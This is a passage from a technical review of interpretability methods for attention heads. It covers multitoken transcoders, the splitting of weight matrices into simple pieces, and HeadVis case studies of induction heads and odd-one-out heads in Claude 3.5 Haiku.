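With both kinds of dictionary, the head is still the unit to explain. Jermyn and colleagues also trained multitoken transcoders, which approximate a whole attention layer instead. They compute features at each source position, move them using a mixture of the layer's real attention patterns, and add the result at the destination. The mixture is learned separately for each feature, so several heads can carry the same feature. Training minimises the error in reconstructing the layer's output, plus a penalty on the number and size of active features.

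The researchers trained one with 100,000 features on a layer of an 18-layer model. Its induction features relied mainly on known induction heads and often used almost the same mixture of heads. Another feature attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. When they limited each feature to one head, reaching the same error took two to four times as many active features, and the features looked worse. They read this as moderate evidence that models spread single behaviours over several heads. A mixture of heads is also more flexible than one head, so some improvement was to be expected.

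Multitoken transcoders copy the model's attention patterns, so they can't explain why any head attended where it did. They help with that question only indirectly. If a behaviour runs through several heads, the inputs to one of them explain only part of it. Other replacements for attention layers are becoming available to outside researchers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs with attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B, built by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

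### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a 2026 paper led by researchers at Goodfire, learns to split each of a model's weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder. Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction. A separate network predicts how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values down while trying to preserve the model's output when unimportant pieces are partly or fully removed. The removals are chosen partly at random and partly by searching for the most damaging combination.

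The model has four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. The decomposition produced about 10,000 live pieces, of which an average token needs 205. Running the model on only the pieces judged important raised its loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model had reached that level after about a tenth of its training, so the pieces miss a fair amount. They also fail under a longer search for damaging combinations, with the divergence from the original output rising from 0.8 after 20 steps to 25 after 160.

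Splitting the query and key weights also splits the attention score. If query piece $c$ reads direction $v_c$ and writes $u_c^h$ into head $h$, and likewise for key piece $c'$, then

$$s^h_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_{c,c'}\big(v_c^\top x_i\big)\,\big(u_c^{h\top}R_{j-i}\,u_{c'}^{h}\big)\,\big(v_{c'}^\top x_j\big).$$

The outer factors measure how active the two pieces are, and they are the same for every head. The middle factor measures how strongly the pieces match in one head at one distance, where $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation from the rotary embeddings. So this split includes position, which the QK attributions left out. The second layer has 15 live query pieces and 48 live key pieces, or 720 possible pairs.

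One query piece is active on nearly every token and takes part in two behaviours:

- With a key piece that is also almost always active, it matches most strongly at short distances. This is the query piece whose deletion wiped out attention to recent tokens, and subtracting just this pair's contribution from the scores did the same.
- With a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which matters on 16% of tokens, it matches more strongly further back. Some heads use this to attend a few tokens back, and one head attends much further.

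A third behaviour is more selective. The query piece for forms of "to be", mentioned earlier, matches a key piece for "it" and another for "there", mainly in one head. This matching is crude. For example, a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The same paper shows that a short list of inputs can be misleading. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With all but six pieces removed, that probability rises to 0.895. None of the six belongs to the query or key weights, so the list doesn't explain why any head attended to "princess". When the search for damaging combinations could restore parts of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. Under the same search, a list of 150 pieces kept it at 0.443.

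### The same head on many inputs

A head that seems to do one thing on a chosen prompt may do something else on ordinary text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking this. The tool plots all of a model's heads by measures such as how often they behave like induction heads. For a chosen head, it shows the texts where attention is strongest, groups the head's queries, keys and outputs by similarity, and calculates QK attributions for any pair of tokens. The group used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku and has released the interface.

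Some induction heads match more than tokens. In one poem, a head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its top QK attribution pairs a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. On the value side, the head copies the line break, as any other induction head would.

Another head had been studied for its role in measuring line width. On a wide range of texts, it does three things. It attends from one line break to an earlier one, between the parts of long words, and from "776" to "1" in "1776", which the tokenizer splits in two. Its queries, keys and outputs also fall into three separate groups. QK attributions on single examples suggested a rule for years that covers 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers ran through all the years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

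For the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, the wider view suggested the opposite. None of its strongest examples was a multiple-choice question, and the active features differed completely from one kind of text to another. But the head's key weights map many of these features close together, although they are nearly at right angles in the residual stream. The head may therefore treat them as one input, roughly "the relevant content". Luger and colleagues lean towards that reading but have looked at only a handful of examples.

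The last head they studied attends to the item that doesn't belong. They used 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The head's weights explain this. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head applies its query and key weights, the average is −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere.

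On real text the head was much harder to read. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it put 0.87 of the attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The top QK attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambia feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written the Zambia feature at "a". This is K-composition, and neither the tokens nor this head's attention pattern would have revealed it. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention to 0.08. With the other African countries the median was only 0.27, so the contrast between countries explains only part of the original 0.87.

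Luger and colleagues examined one pair of tokens at a time, and they point out that this would hide any rule that depends on competition between keys. Suppose a head gives token A a score of 8, token B a score of 5 and one other token a score of 0. B gets 5% of the attention when A is present and 99% when A is absent, but the QK attributions for B are the same in both cases.
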